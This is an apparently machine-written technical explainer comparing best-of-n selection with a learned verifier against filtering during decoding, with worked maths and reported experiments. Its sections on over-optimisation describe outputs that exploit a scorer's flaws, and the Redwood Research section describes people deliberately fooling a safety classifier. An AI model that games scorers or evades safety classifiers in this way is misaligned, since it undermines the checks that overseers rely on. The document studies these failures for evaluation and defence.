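# Best-of-n sampling with a learned verifier compared with filtering during decoding: cost, coverage and over-optimisation

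## Sampling, learned scorers and the two ways to use them

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, some better than others. Best-of-n sampling and filtering during decoding both make use of this variation. In both methods, scores from a second model, trained to rate the quality of text, are used to select the answer the user receives. Best-of-n sampling generates n complete answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Filtering during decoding scores answers while they are still unfinished, and drops the weak ones or makes them less likely to continue. Neither method changes the language model that writes the candidates, so we call it the base model. A completion is one full answer from the base model.

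### How a language model writes a completion

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities. The sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such procedures, points out that this amounts to drawing a whole completion from the model's distribution over completions, because the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

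Repeated sampling gives different completions because each token is drawn at random. The probabilities for each token depend on the text so far, so two completions that first differ at the fifth word may be solving the problem in quite different ways by the fiftieth. Sampling also doesn't go back to change earlier tokens. A model can write that its last line was wrong and start again, but the wrong line stays in the text.

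A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The sampling program divides each logit by the temperature τ before computing probabilities:

p(token) ∝ exp(logit / τ)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20 at τ = 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At τ = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at τ = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As τ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

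Both selection methods need a temperature well above zero, because greedy decoding would produce n identical completions and give the scorer nothing to choose from. Too high a temperature introduces errors by making unlikely tokens more common. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used temperature 0 to generate a single answer and 0.7 to generate a hundred.

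### How a learned scorer gets its numbers

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. The standard example is code, and Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* that unit tests easily pick out the correct program among many samples. Most prompts come with no such test, so a learned scorer has to take its place. A learned scorer is a trained model that takes a prompt and a piece of text and returns a number meant to track the text's quality. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces a single number instead of a probability for every token.

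The commonest training data are pairwise preferences. People look at two completions of the same prompt and mark the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons of this kind between summaries of Reddit posts. Getting from choices between pairs to a score for a single text takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each completion has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers completion A to completion B depends on the difference between their scores:

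P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scorer to minimise −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the comparisons. This loss is large when the scorer ranks the rejected completion higher and close to zero when the chosen one leads by a wide margin.

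The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.3 has no meaning on its own. The two completions in a pair also always answer the same prompt, so the loss does not determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. This does not affect best-of-n, which only compares completions of one prompt, but it can badly affect a threshold filter, which accepts any completion above a fixed score and resamples otherwise.

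Where answers are simply right or wrong, the labels can be too. Cobbe and colleagues labelled each sampled solution to a school maths problem by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a scorer to output the probability of correctness. A scorer that judges whether an answer is correct or acceptable is a verifier. With z = 1 for a correct solution, z = 0 for an incorrect one, and p for the predicted probability, the loss is

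−[z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)]

A verifier does not need pairs of solutions, and its score is meaningful without comparison to other scores. If the verifier is well calibrated, nine in ten of the solutions it scores at 0.9 are correct.

Either way, training produces a proxy score that doesn't always match the true quality users want. Cobbe and colleagues' labels count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Preference labels are noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Their scorers also tended to give longer summaries higher scores. When people had edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the larger scorer ranked the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

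### Whole answers, single steps and verdicts in words

The simplest scorer gives one number to a finished answer. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to output a prediction after every token, although the label came only from the final answer. The prediction at the last token scores the whole answer, and earlier predictions estimate how the answer will turn out, so the same model can also serve as the prefix scorer that filtering during decoding needs.

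A process reward model rates each reasoning step instead. Annotators mark every step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the mark at the end of the step. Lambert cautions that these marks don't necessarily show whether a step helps reach the answer, since a line of algebra can be valid but unhelpful. Marking steps by hand is expensive. Ji and colleagues list several methods that automate it, some of which sample many continuations from a step and count how many end in the right answer. A process reward model trained on such counts is in effect a prefix scorer, because the label measures how often the step leads to a right answer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training that treats each step as a separate classification problem can distribute scores poorly over a solution.

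Other scorers are language models that give their verdict in words, either because a developer prompts them to act as judge or because they have had training for it. Someone still has to turn the words into a ranking. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for scorers, uses three conversions:

- the log-probability that the judge answers "YES" when asked whether a response is good
- a whole-number grade from 1 to 10, with a default of 5 if no grade can be extracted after three attempts
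- an ordering of four responses shown together in random order, worth 4 points for the best down to 1 for the worst.

Judges of this kind can explain what is wrong with an answer, unlike scorers that output only a number. They are also known to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position.

The evidence has changed on whether judges that generate text rank responses better than scorers with a numerical output. Lambert's textbook reports that these judges do worse on standard evaluations, but *RRC* (2026) reports that they ordered responses significantly better after training on the same preference data. Most of that advantage disappeared when the experimenters used the judges' outputs as numerical rewards in training. Best-of-n needs only the order of the responses, so it stands to benefit from such a judge. The case for using one with a fixed cut-off is weaker because a cut-off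 depends on the numbers themselves.

### One prompt, both ways

Take the prompt "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?" The right answer is £8. Suppose the base model writes the four completions below, and a verifier gives the scores shown (all invented for illustration).

| Completion | Score of the opening | Score when finished |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Twelve pens make four groups of three. 4 × £2 = £8." | 0.80 | 0.93 |
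| B. "Each pen costs £2. 12 × £2 = £24." | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| C. "Half of 12 is 6. 6 × £3 = £18." | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| D. "One pen costs about £0.67. 12 × £0.67 = £8.04." | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Best-of-4 ignores the middle column. The base model finishes all four completions, the verifier scores each one, and the user gets A.

Filtering during decoding scores the four candidates after their first sentence. With a cut-off at 0.5, it drops B and C, completes A and D, and returns A after scoring the finished completions. If an opening takes 8 tokens and a full completion takes 20, the base model writes 4 × 8 + 2 × 12 = 56 tokens instead of 80, but the scorer runs six times instead of four. Gentler versions make low-scoring continuations less likely to be sampled instead of dropping them.

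Both methods return the same answer here because the early scores happen to favour the completion that ends correctly. If completion B had continued with "no, that is the price of three" and reached £8, best-of-4 would have had a second correct answer to choose from, but the filter would have discarded B before it reached that answer.

### Cost, coverage and over-optimisation

A choice between the two methods turns on three questions.

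The example shows the basic trade-off: filtering during decoding generates fewer tokens from the base model but runs the scorer more often. Whether this saves computation depends on how large the scorer is and how often it runs. Time also matters. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) names two bottlenecks of parallel sampling, which are waiting for many full solutions and picking the correct one from the pool.

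Coverage is the chance that at least one of the sampled completions is good. Cobbe and colleagues measured it as test@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Coverage is the upper limit on selection accuracy, the chance that the returned completion is good, because a scorer can only select from completions that were sampled. Any gap between the two comes from the scorer selecting a bad completion when a good one was available. Filtering can raise coverage by using the tokens saved on poor openings to sample new ones, but it lowers coverage when it discards openings that would have led to good completions.

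Over-optimisation occurs when selection exploits the scorer's flaws, so that the proxy score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Suppose one completion in 5,000 gives the wrong answer to the pen question, £24, but sets out the working so neatly that the verifier scores it 0.97. Such a completion will almost never appear among four samples, but it probably will among 10,000, and it will then outscore the correct answer. Cobbe and colleagues observed over-optimisation when they ranked more than 400 completions per problem.

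*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines h(r) as the probability that a completion with score r is correct. Selecting for higher scores helps as long as h rises with r. It stops helping where h levels off and does harm where h falls. In practice, the highest scores are rare, so there is little data on h in that range.

To compare how hard different methods push, researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far a method moves outputs from the base model's own distribution. With p for the base model's probability of an outcome and q for its probability after selection, it is the sum over outcomes of q ln(q/p), in units called nats. Let the base model give a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. Best-of-2 with a perfect scorer returns a bad answer only if both samples are bad, a quarter of the time, so q is 0.75 for good and 0.25 for bad:

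0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats

KL divergence is 0 with no selection and ln 2, or 0.693, when the scorer always returns a good answer. A scorer that returned bad answers three times in four would give 0.131, the same as one that returned good answers three times in four, because KL divergence measures how far selection shifts the output, not whether it improves it. The size of the shift matters because a scorer learns from a certain range of text, and its scores become less reliable as selection moves further from that range. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one reason for penalising KL divergence when they trained a model against their scorer.

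### Where the methods came from

Researchers first developed reranking of candidate lists for parsing and speech recognition, before large language models existed. Stiennon and colleagues applied best-of-n to summaries in 2020 to see how quality changed as they selected more strongly with a scorer trained on human preferences. Two papers from OpenAI followed in late 2021. Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier to choose among 100 solutions to each maths problem, and Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied best-of-n to a model that answers questions by searching the web. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Filtering during decoding also has several precursors, and Yang and Klein (2021) gave the clearest early account of it in *FUDGE*. They trained a classifier on the beginnings of texts to predict whether the finished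 text would have a wanted property, such as formality. At each step they multiplied the base model's probability for each of its 200 most likely next tokens by the classifier's prediction for the text with that token added, then rescaled the results and sampled from them.

Commercial systems now use methods related to best-of-n. Lambert mentions the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query. The candidates, once paragraphs, can now be entire working sessions in which a model runs commands and edits files. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined 180 such runs, five on each of 36 command-line tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. A language-model judge scored the runs, and competing runs often received similar scores, with a median gap of 0.049 and 14 of the 36 gaps below 0.02. When gaps are that small, a little noise in the scorer can change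 which run is chosen.

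## How to run best-of-n selection

Running best-of-n takes five steps: sampling, removing duplicates, scoring, selecting and breaking ties. Each one leaves the developer a choice.

### Sampling

The program draws each completion independently, so it can generate all n at the same time. Cobbe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tested selection on questions about long videos, used 0.8, and *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* by Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used 1.0. A developer who has questions with known answers can try several temperatures on them and keep the one that works best, as Cobbe and colleagues did.

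The base model's training also affects how much its samples vary. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs for 100 passes over several thousand maths problems. Accuracy on a single answer kept improving, but coverage over 100 samples peaked within the first few passes and then declined, because the model became overconfident and its samples included fewer ways of solving a problem. A base model tuned to give the best single answer can therefore be a poor source of candidates.

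### Duplicates and unreadable answers

On prompts with short answers, the base model often produces identical completions. A deterministic scorer gives these copies equal scores, so removing them before scoring saves work without changing the top score. The program should still record the number of copies, because voting rules use it. Two completions that reach the same final answer through different working are not duplicates, since one may contain a mistake.

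Some completions contain no final answer that a program can extract. *Selecting or Solving?* found no such answer in 1.06% of 14,696 completions and left those completions out of the vote.

### Scoring

Using the base model's own probability for each completion as its score can work very badly, although it needs no second model. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) compared rules for choosing among 40 answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to each problem from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school maths problems. Choosing the most probable completion gave the right answer 42.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for choosing the most common final answer.

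A scorer's accuracy also depends on the information it has. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, used a language-model judge to choose between patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. When they kept the patches the same but gave the judge access to the project's code, its accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch rose from 54% to 59%, counting ties as half, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

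### Selecting from eight scored answers

The earlier pen question was "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?" Suppose the base model writes eight differently worded completions for it, and a verifier gives them the following invented scores.

| Completion | Working | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four groups of three, 4 × £2 | £8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 12 × £2 | £24 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Three groups of four, 3 × £2 | £6 | 0.91 |
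| 4 | 12 × £2 | £24 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × £2 | £8 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 12 × £2 | £24 | 0.30 |
| 7 | Six pens cost £4, so double it | £8 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 12 × £2 | £24 | 0.25 |

**Top score** is the standard rule. Here it returns completion 3, which is wrong, because one bad mistake by the verifier is enough to make this rule fail.

**Majority vote.** The program ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer. This method is also called self-consistency. Here it returns £24, which has four of the eight votes. Voting fails when the base model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

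**Score-weighted vote.** The program adds up the scores for each final answer. The totals are 2.25 for £8, 0.91 for £6 and 0.90 for £24, so it returns £8 and can show the user completion 1, which has the highest score of those with that answer. Neither the verifier's mistake nor the base model's common error is enough on its own to change the result. But if the verifier had given each £24 completion 0.60, their total would have been 2.40 and the program would have returned £24.

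Weighted voting needs scores on a meaningful scale, such as probabilities of correctness. Adding 10 to every score would leave the top-scored completion unchanged, but the totals would become 32.25 for £8 and 40.90 for £24, so £24 would win the vote. Training a scorer on pairwise preferences fixes only the differences between its scores, so a developer would have to convert the scores before using them as weights. Both kinds of vote also need final answers that a program can match, which rules out most essays and summaries.

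In **pairwise comparison**, a judge reads two completions at a time and picks the better one. Guan and Du (2026) argue in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* that this makes errors easier to notice. For example, completion 3 looks plausible alone, but comparing it with completion 1 shows that one has three groups of four and the other has four groups of three. The judge then only has to work out which grouping fits the price.

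The program can compare every pair of completions and return the one with the most wins, which takes 28 comparisons for eight completions. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that this rule returns a good answer if the judge is right about every pair that contains one good and one bad answer, however it decides the other pairs. In the example, each of the three correct completions beats all five incorrect ones, so it has at least five wins. An incorrect completion can beat only the other four incorrect ones, so it has at most four.

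This rule can also give the right result when the judge makes some mistakes. If the judge wrongly picks completion 3 over completion 1, completion 3 still has at most five wins. The judge also compares completions 5 and 7, and whichever it picks has at least six wins.

A knockout tournament among eight completions needs only seven matches, because each match eliminates one completion. But a good answer is eliminated if it loses a single match, which is a serious risk when it is the only good one. Guan and Du redrew their brackets five times per problem, and the results changed little because most problems had several correct candidates.

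**Listwise comparison.** A judge can instead read all eight completions together and pick the best. This takes a single call, but the judge may favour certain positions in the list. The weakest verifier in *Selecting or Solving?* chose option A on one five-option benchmark up to 8 percentage points more often than A was correct. Judges that compare pairs have the same bias. To correct for this, Guan and Du asked about each pair in both orders, kept the preference if the two verdicts agreed, and otherwise chose at random, which doubles the number of calls.

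### Breaking ties

A scorer with a finely graded numerical output rarely gives two different completions the same score, but ties are common when the score is a grade out of ten or a count of approvals. Sunkaraneni and colleagues scored answers to GSM-Plus, another set of maths problems, by having judges accept or reject each answer separately. As the number of candidates rose from two to eight, the share of problems with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93%, so the extra candidates were of little use to that scoring method. Pairwise comparison continued to recover 77% to 80% of the difference between the accuracy of a single answer and coverage.

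One solution is to start with a test that takes little compute, then compare the completions that pass more carefully. On SWE-bench Verified, Sunkaraneni and colleagues' judges first rejected patches individually, then compared the rest in pairs. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, selection from eight attempts solved 76.4%, and at least one of the eight was correct on 79.0%. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab used a similar two-stage method. It sampled ten candidate edits, along with tests written by the model, kept the three edits that passed the most tests, and ran a separate selection process on them.

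Votes can also tie, as they did in *Selecting or Solving?* on 4% of questions in one benchmark and 6% in another. The program returned whichever tied answer had appeared first. Other tie-breaking rules that also made no use of the correct answer changed the margin between a verifier and the vote by up to 1.23 points. A reported difference of less than about a point between two selection methods may therefore come from the tie-breaking rule.

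### How the rules compare in experiments

Fadeeva and colleagues compared plain and score-weighted votes on five benchmarks, using completions from a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. With 25 completions, weighting raised average accuracy from 56.2% to 59.4%. With five, it raised the average from 53.0% to 54.5% but lowered accuracy on the Knights and Knaves logic puzzles from 54.6% to 51.4%. These puzzles were outside the verifier's training data, which came from mathematics, and with only 100 of them, the drop could also be partly noise.

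Guan and Du tried several selection rules on the same eight completions per problem. In their tournament, five judges compare two completions at a time, each on one criterion, such as logical soundness, and the completion that most judges prefer wins the match. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT) and on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a hard test covering many academic subjects.

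| Selection rule | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HMMT | GPT-5.2, HLE | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 96.7 | 50.5 | 48.0 |
| Top score from a learned scorer | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 97.3 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| Most approvals from five judges | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 96.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| Knockout, one general question asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 95.3 | 49.5 | 43.3 |
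| Knockout, five criteria | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 98.0 | 54.8 | 49.7 |

The fairest test of pairwise comparison compares the five-criteria knockout with the approval count, because both use the same judges and criteria. The knockout is ahead in every column, by 1.3 to 4.7 points. But pairwise comparison is not enough by itself. When the judge was asked only which solution was better, the knockout did worse than the approval count throughout, and with Gemini it did worse than a plain majority vote. The learned scorer was a different model from the judges, so its results don't isolate the effect of the top-score rule. The five-criteria knockout uses up to about four times as many input tokens as the approval count, and its rounds have to run one after another.

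Repeating a comparison helps less than it would if the votes were independent, because votes from one judge tend to share the same mistakes. If a judge prefers a good answer to a bad one with probability 1/2 + σ, and its votes are independent, the majority of r votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.1, 116 such votes guarantee an error rate below 10%. In practice, asking the general question five times instead of once raised GPT-5.2's AIME score only from 66.7% to 69.3%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gained less than a point on SWE-bench by going from one vote per pair to three, and further votes added little.

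### The GSM8K verifier

Cobbe and colleagues' work in 2021 is still the standard example of a verifier trained for best-of-n. GSM8K has 8,500 problems that take between two and eight steps of arithmetic, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. They trained the system in three stages:

1. Train the base model for two passes on the training problems, stopping there to keep its samples varied.
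2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by whether its final answer is correct.
3. Train the verifier for one pass on these solutions, about 750,000 in all.

Because the solutions came from the base model, the verifier was trained on the kinds of mistakes it would later need to detect. Starting the verifier from the base model's weights worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. The researchers suspected that familiarity with the base model's style made its solutions easier to judge.

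When a 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among 100 solutions from a model of the same size, the chosen answers were slightly more accurate than single answers from a 175-billion-parameter model, a gain equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger. OpenAI reported that the system was nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and scored 55% on a test where a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%. The gain depended on having enough training problems, because with too few the verifier seemed to memorise their answers instead of learning what correct reasoning looks like.

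Cobbe and colleagues found that a large base model with a small verifier did much better than a small base model with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier might be relying on fairly crude cues to tell good solutions from bad ones, which would also make it easier to fool. Accuracy rose as they increased n to 400 and then started to fall. They attributed the fall to over-optimisation, with larger samples more likely to include wrong solutions that fool the verifier. They used 100 completions in most experiments because this gave most of the benefit with modest compute.

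They also had the top-scored solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 completions, voting worked best when limited to the top three to five, and with 3,200, to roughly the top 30. In the pen example, a vote among the top three (completions 3, 1 and 5) returns £8. A wrong solution that the verifier scores highly can win such a vote only if enough other high-scoring solutions give the same answer.

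### How selection changes the output

Best-of-n with the top-score rule changes the distribution of answers in a way that depends mostly on n. Suppose no two completions have the same score, and draw one more sample from the base model. Each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest score, so the extra sample is highest with probability 1/(n + 1), and the selected completion scores higher than it with probability n/(n + 1).

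The KL divergence takes a little more work. For any completion, let u be the share of the base model's output that scores no higher. If every individual completion is very unlikely, u for a fresh sample is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n has u below some value t only if all n samples do, which has probability tⁿ. Its density at u is therefore n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a fresh sample, and

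KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Chance of beating a fresh sample | Chance of being in the top-scoring 10% | KL divergence, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 19% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 34% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 81% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 99.9% | 3.17 |

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so quadrupling the samples from 16 to 64 adds only 1.34 nats.

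"Beating" here means only getting a higher score from the same scorer. The formula gives 98% for n = 64, but people preferred Nakano and colleagues' best-of-64 answers only 68% of the time. The difference shows how far the proxy score was from people's preferences.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. The true value is lower when the n samples can include repeats. In the earlier example with one good and one bad output, equally likely, best-of-2 had a KL divergence of 0.131 nats, below the formula's value of 0.19 in the table. As n grows, the formula's value keeps rising, but the true value never exceeds 0.693 nats. The chance of beating a fresh sample, counting ties as half, also never exceeds 75%, because half of all fresh samples are also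 the good output.

The formula is accurate when the returned completion had a probability far below 1/n under the base model. This usually holds for long answers, but not for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around 20 samples. For such prompts they give another upper bound, the average over returned completions of

ln[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε]

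where ε is the base model's probability for the returned completion. With ε = 0.5 and n = 64 this gives 0.693, compared with 3.17 from the usual formula. When every completion is rare, the usual formula is tighter, by (n − 1)/n. Since the earlier papers overstated how far best-of-n moves from the base model, the improvement it gives for a certain KL divergence is at least as good as they reported.

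### A large-scale use

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 96.5% on the physics questions. These scores used a learned scoring model and as much computation as 256 independent samples, each with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy kept improving with more samples after majority voting had stopped improving. Anthropic described this as research and did not include parallel sampling in the model it released.

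Anthropic seems to have continued using parallel compute in its evaluations. *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), a web page by the coding-agent maker Verdent, lists Anthropic's score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench as 77.2%, or 82.0% with parallel compute. The page gives no selection rule, so the higher score may not come from a learned scorer.

### Is the verifier selecting or solving?

A model that can judge answers can often solve the problem itself. If such a verifier beats the majority vote, it may be choosing well among the candidates, or it may be solving the problem without using them. In the second case, the developer could skip generating the n samples and have the verifier answer the problem directly.

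*Selecting or Solving?* separates these possibilities by giving the verifier the same questions with the candidates withheld. The difference between its accuracy with and without them shows how much the candidates help. The experimenters sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3.5-27B, and each verifier watched frames from the video before choosing. Some of the results, in percentages of correct answers, were:

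| Benchmark and verifier | Majority vote | Verifier without candidates | Verifier with candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes, Phi-3.5-Vision | 58.9 | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| VRBench, Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0 | 84.1 | 87.8 |

On TempCompass, the verifier beat the vote by 8 points but did slightly better without seeing the candidates, so reading them took extra compute without improving accuracy. On Video-Holmes, Phi-3.5-Vision gained 19 points from seeing the candidates but still scored 7 points below the vote, so a developer would do better to drop it and count votes. A large gain from the candidates often just means that the verifier is bad at solving the questions itself. Only GPT-5.6 Sol beat both the vote and its own unaided answers when shown the candidates.

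Even that result may overstate how well the verifier selects, because it can return an answer that none of the candidates gave, and ordinary scoring counts that as a successful selection if the answer is correct. When the experimenters gave credit only for correct answers that appeared among the candidates, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote fell from 3.1 points to 1.8, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. On TempCompass, the same change reduced Muse Spark's accuracy from 87.2% to 83.3%, still above the vote's accuracy.

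The test needs only one extra call per question on a set with known answers, but it works only for verifiers that can produce their own answers. A scorer that outputs a single number produces no output without candidates, so the developer can only compare its choices with the majority vote.

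## How to filter while the text is being written

Filtering methods differ mainly in how much text the base model writes between checks. A threshold filter checks each whole answer, step-level beam search checks after each reasoning step, and blockwise selection checks after a fixed number of tokens. Token re-weighting uses the scorer at every token.

### Threshold filter with resampling

A threshold filter reads only finished text, which makes it the simplest case to compare the others with. The program works as follows:

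1. Sample one completion from the base model and score it.
2. If the score passes the cut-off, return the completion.
3. Otherwise discard it and sample again.
4. After a set number of failures, return nothing or a fixed fallback answer.

The number of samples depends on the prompt. If a completion passes with probability a, filtering takes 1/a samples on average, which is 2 when a is 0.5 and 20 when a is 0.05. The filter removes unacceptable completions without changing the relative probabilities of the rest, so each acceptable one becomes 1/a times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore ln(1/a), or 0.69 nats when a is 0.5.

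Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a filter of this kind in 2022 and described it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The base model continued three sentences of fan fiction with one more. A much smaller classifier then had to block any sentence in which a character was injured.

For labelling, a completion counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than a reader would have expected. The injury had to start by the end of the completion and be serious enough to leave a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

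A stricter cut-off blocks more injuries but can make the stories worse. To set the cut-off, the researchers asked contractors to compare pairs of unfiltered completions and choose the higher-quality one, with ties counting as half a win. For each possible cut-off, they calculated how often the completions that passed had won. A result of 50% meant that filtering did not reduce quality. They chose the strictest cut-off that kept the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 48%. For the final classifier, this cut-off was an injury score of 0.18%, and any completion scoring higher was rejected. In a direct test on 5,000 prompts, the filtered completions won 49.4% of comparisons with unfiltered ones.

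At these cut-offs, the classifiers rejected about 25% of random completions but 50–60% of those proposed during resampling. The second figure is higher because prompts that often lead to injuries need more attempts, so they supply more of the samples. For example, if a filter accepts 90% of completions for one prompt and 30% for another, the average rejection rate with one sample from each is 40%. Resampling until both prompts have an accepted completion takes 1.1 + 3.3 = 4.4 samples on average, of which two pass, so the rejection rate is 55%. Redwood's program stopped resampling a prompt after 100 attempts.

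The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious completions in a test set of about 100,000. The researchers estimated that the filtered system would produce an injurious completion about twice in 100,000 prompts, although with so few misses the true rate could be considerably higher. They attributed much of this reliability to the strict cut-off, which might reduce quality more on other tasks. People could still fool the classifier deliberately. Contractors with an editing tool needed 26 minutes on average to write an injurious example that passed, twice as long as for a classifier that had not been trained on such examples.

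### What a score for unfinished text should measure

A scorer for unfinished text has to estimate how good the finished text is likely to be. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, show that if a search commits to one opening and returns one completion of it, the ideal score is the expected quality of that completion, which they call the continuation value. An opening that contains a mistake can therefore get a high score if the base model usually corrects it.

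A program can estimate this value directly by having the base model finish the opening many times and averaging the results. This requires generating a lot of text, so most methods train a scorer to predict the value instead. Some use the base model's probability for the opening, which measures how likely the text is rather than its quality.

For some requirements, a program can check unfinished text with certainty. If an answer must be under 100 words, an opening of 120 words has already failed. Hariri and colleagues call a check sound if it rejects an opening only when every possible continuation would fail. Learned scorers generally don't guarantee this.

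### Step-level beam search

Beam search develops several unfinished answers, called beams, at the same time. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used it on competition maths problems with a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. With N beams and M continuations per surviving beam, their procedure was:

1. Sample N first steps.
2. Score each one with the process reward model.
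3. Keep the N/M steps with the highest scores.
4. Sample M next steps from each of these, which brings the number of beams back to N.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers end, or for at most 40 rounds.
6. Choose among the N final answers with a score-weighted vote.

In the first pen example, the four openings scored 0.80, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65. With N = 4 and M = 2, beam search would keep A and D and write two continuations of each. All four final answers would therefore begin with A or D, whereas the answers in best-of-4 would have four separate openings.

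The program also needs to know where a step ends. A common solution is to prompt the base model to put a blank line between steps, then pause generation at each blank line. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) uses this method with four candidate steps per beam, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 20 steps.

Snell and colleagues first trained their scorer on a public set of human step labels, but even best-of-n could easily exploit its mistakes. They suspected this was because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4, while their base model was a version of PaLM 2. They then trained a scorer on continuations sampled from their base model, so its scores estimate continuation value for that model.

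Lookahead search is one of several variants that change what happens between checks. The base model writes up to k further steps at temperature 0 before the scorer rates the current one. The further steps should make the score more accurate, but they take more compute, which Snell and colleagues count as N × (k + 1) samples instead of N.

Another variant keeps the beams from becoming too similar. In ordinary beam search, every surviving beam can come from the same first step. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes diverse verifier tree search, which divides the beams into N/M groups and searches each one independently, so a high-scoring step in one group can't eliminate steps in another. With N = 16 and M = 4, there are four groups, and each keeps the best of its own four steps.

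In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied g, the number of steps between runs of the scorer. After each selection, the model extends the surviving beams by g − 1 steps without branching, then branches for one step before the next check. This is ordinary beam search when g = 1 and best-of-n when g equals the number of steps in a full solution, so other values of g give methods between the two.

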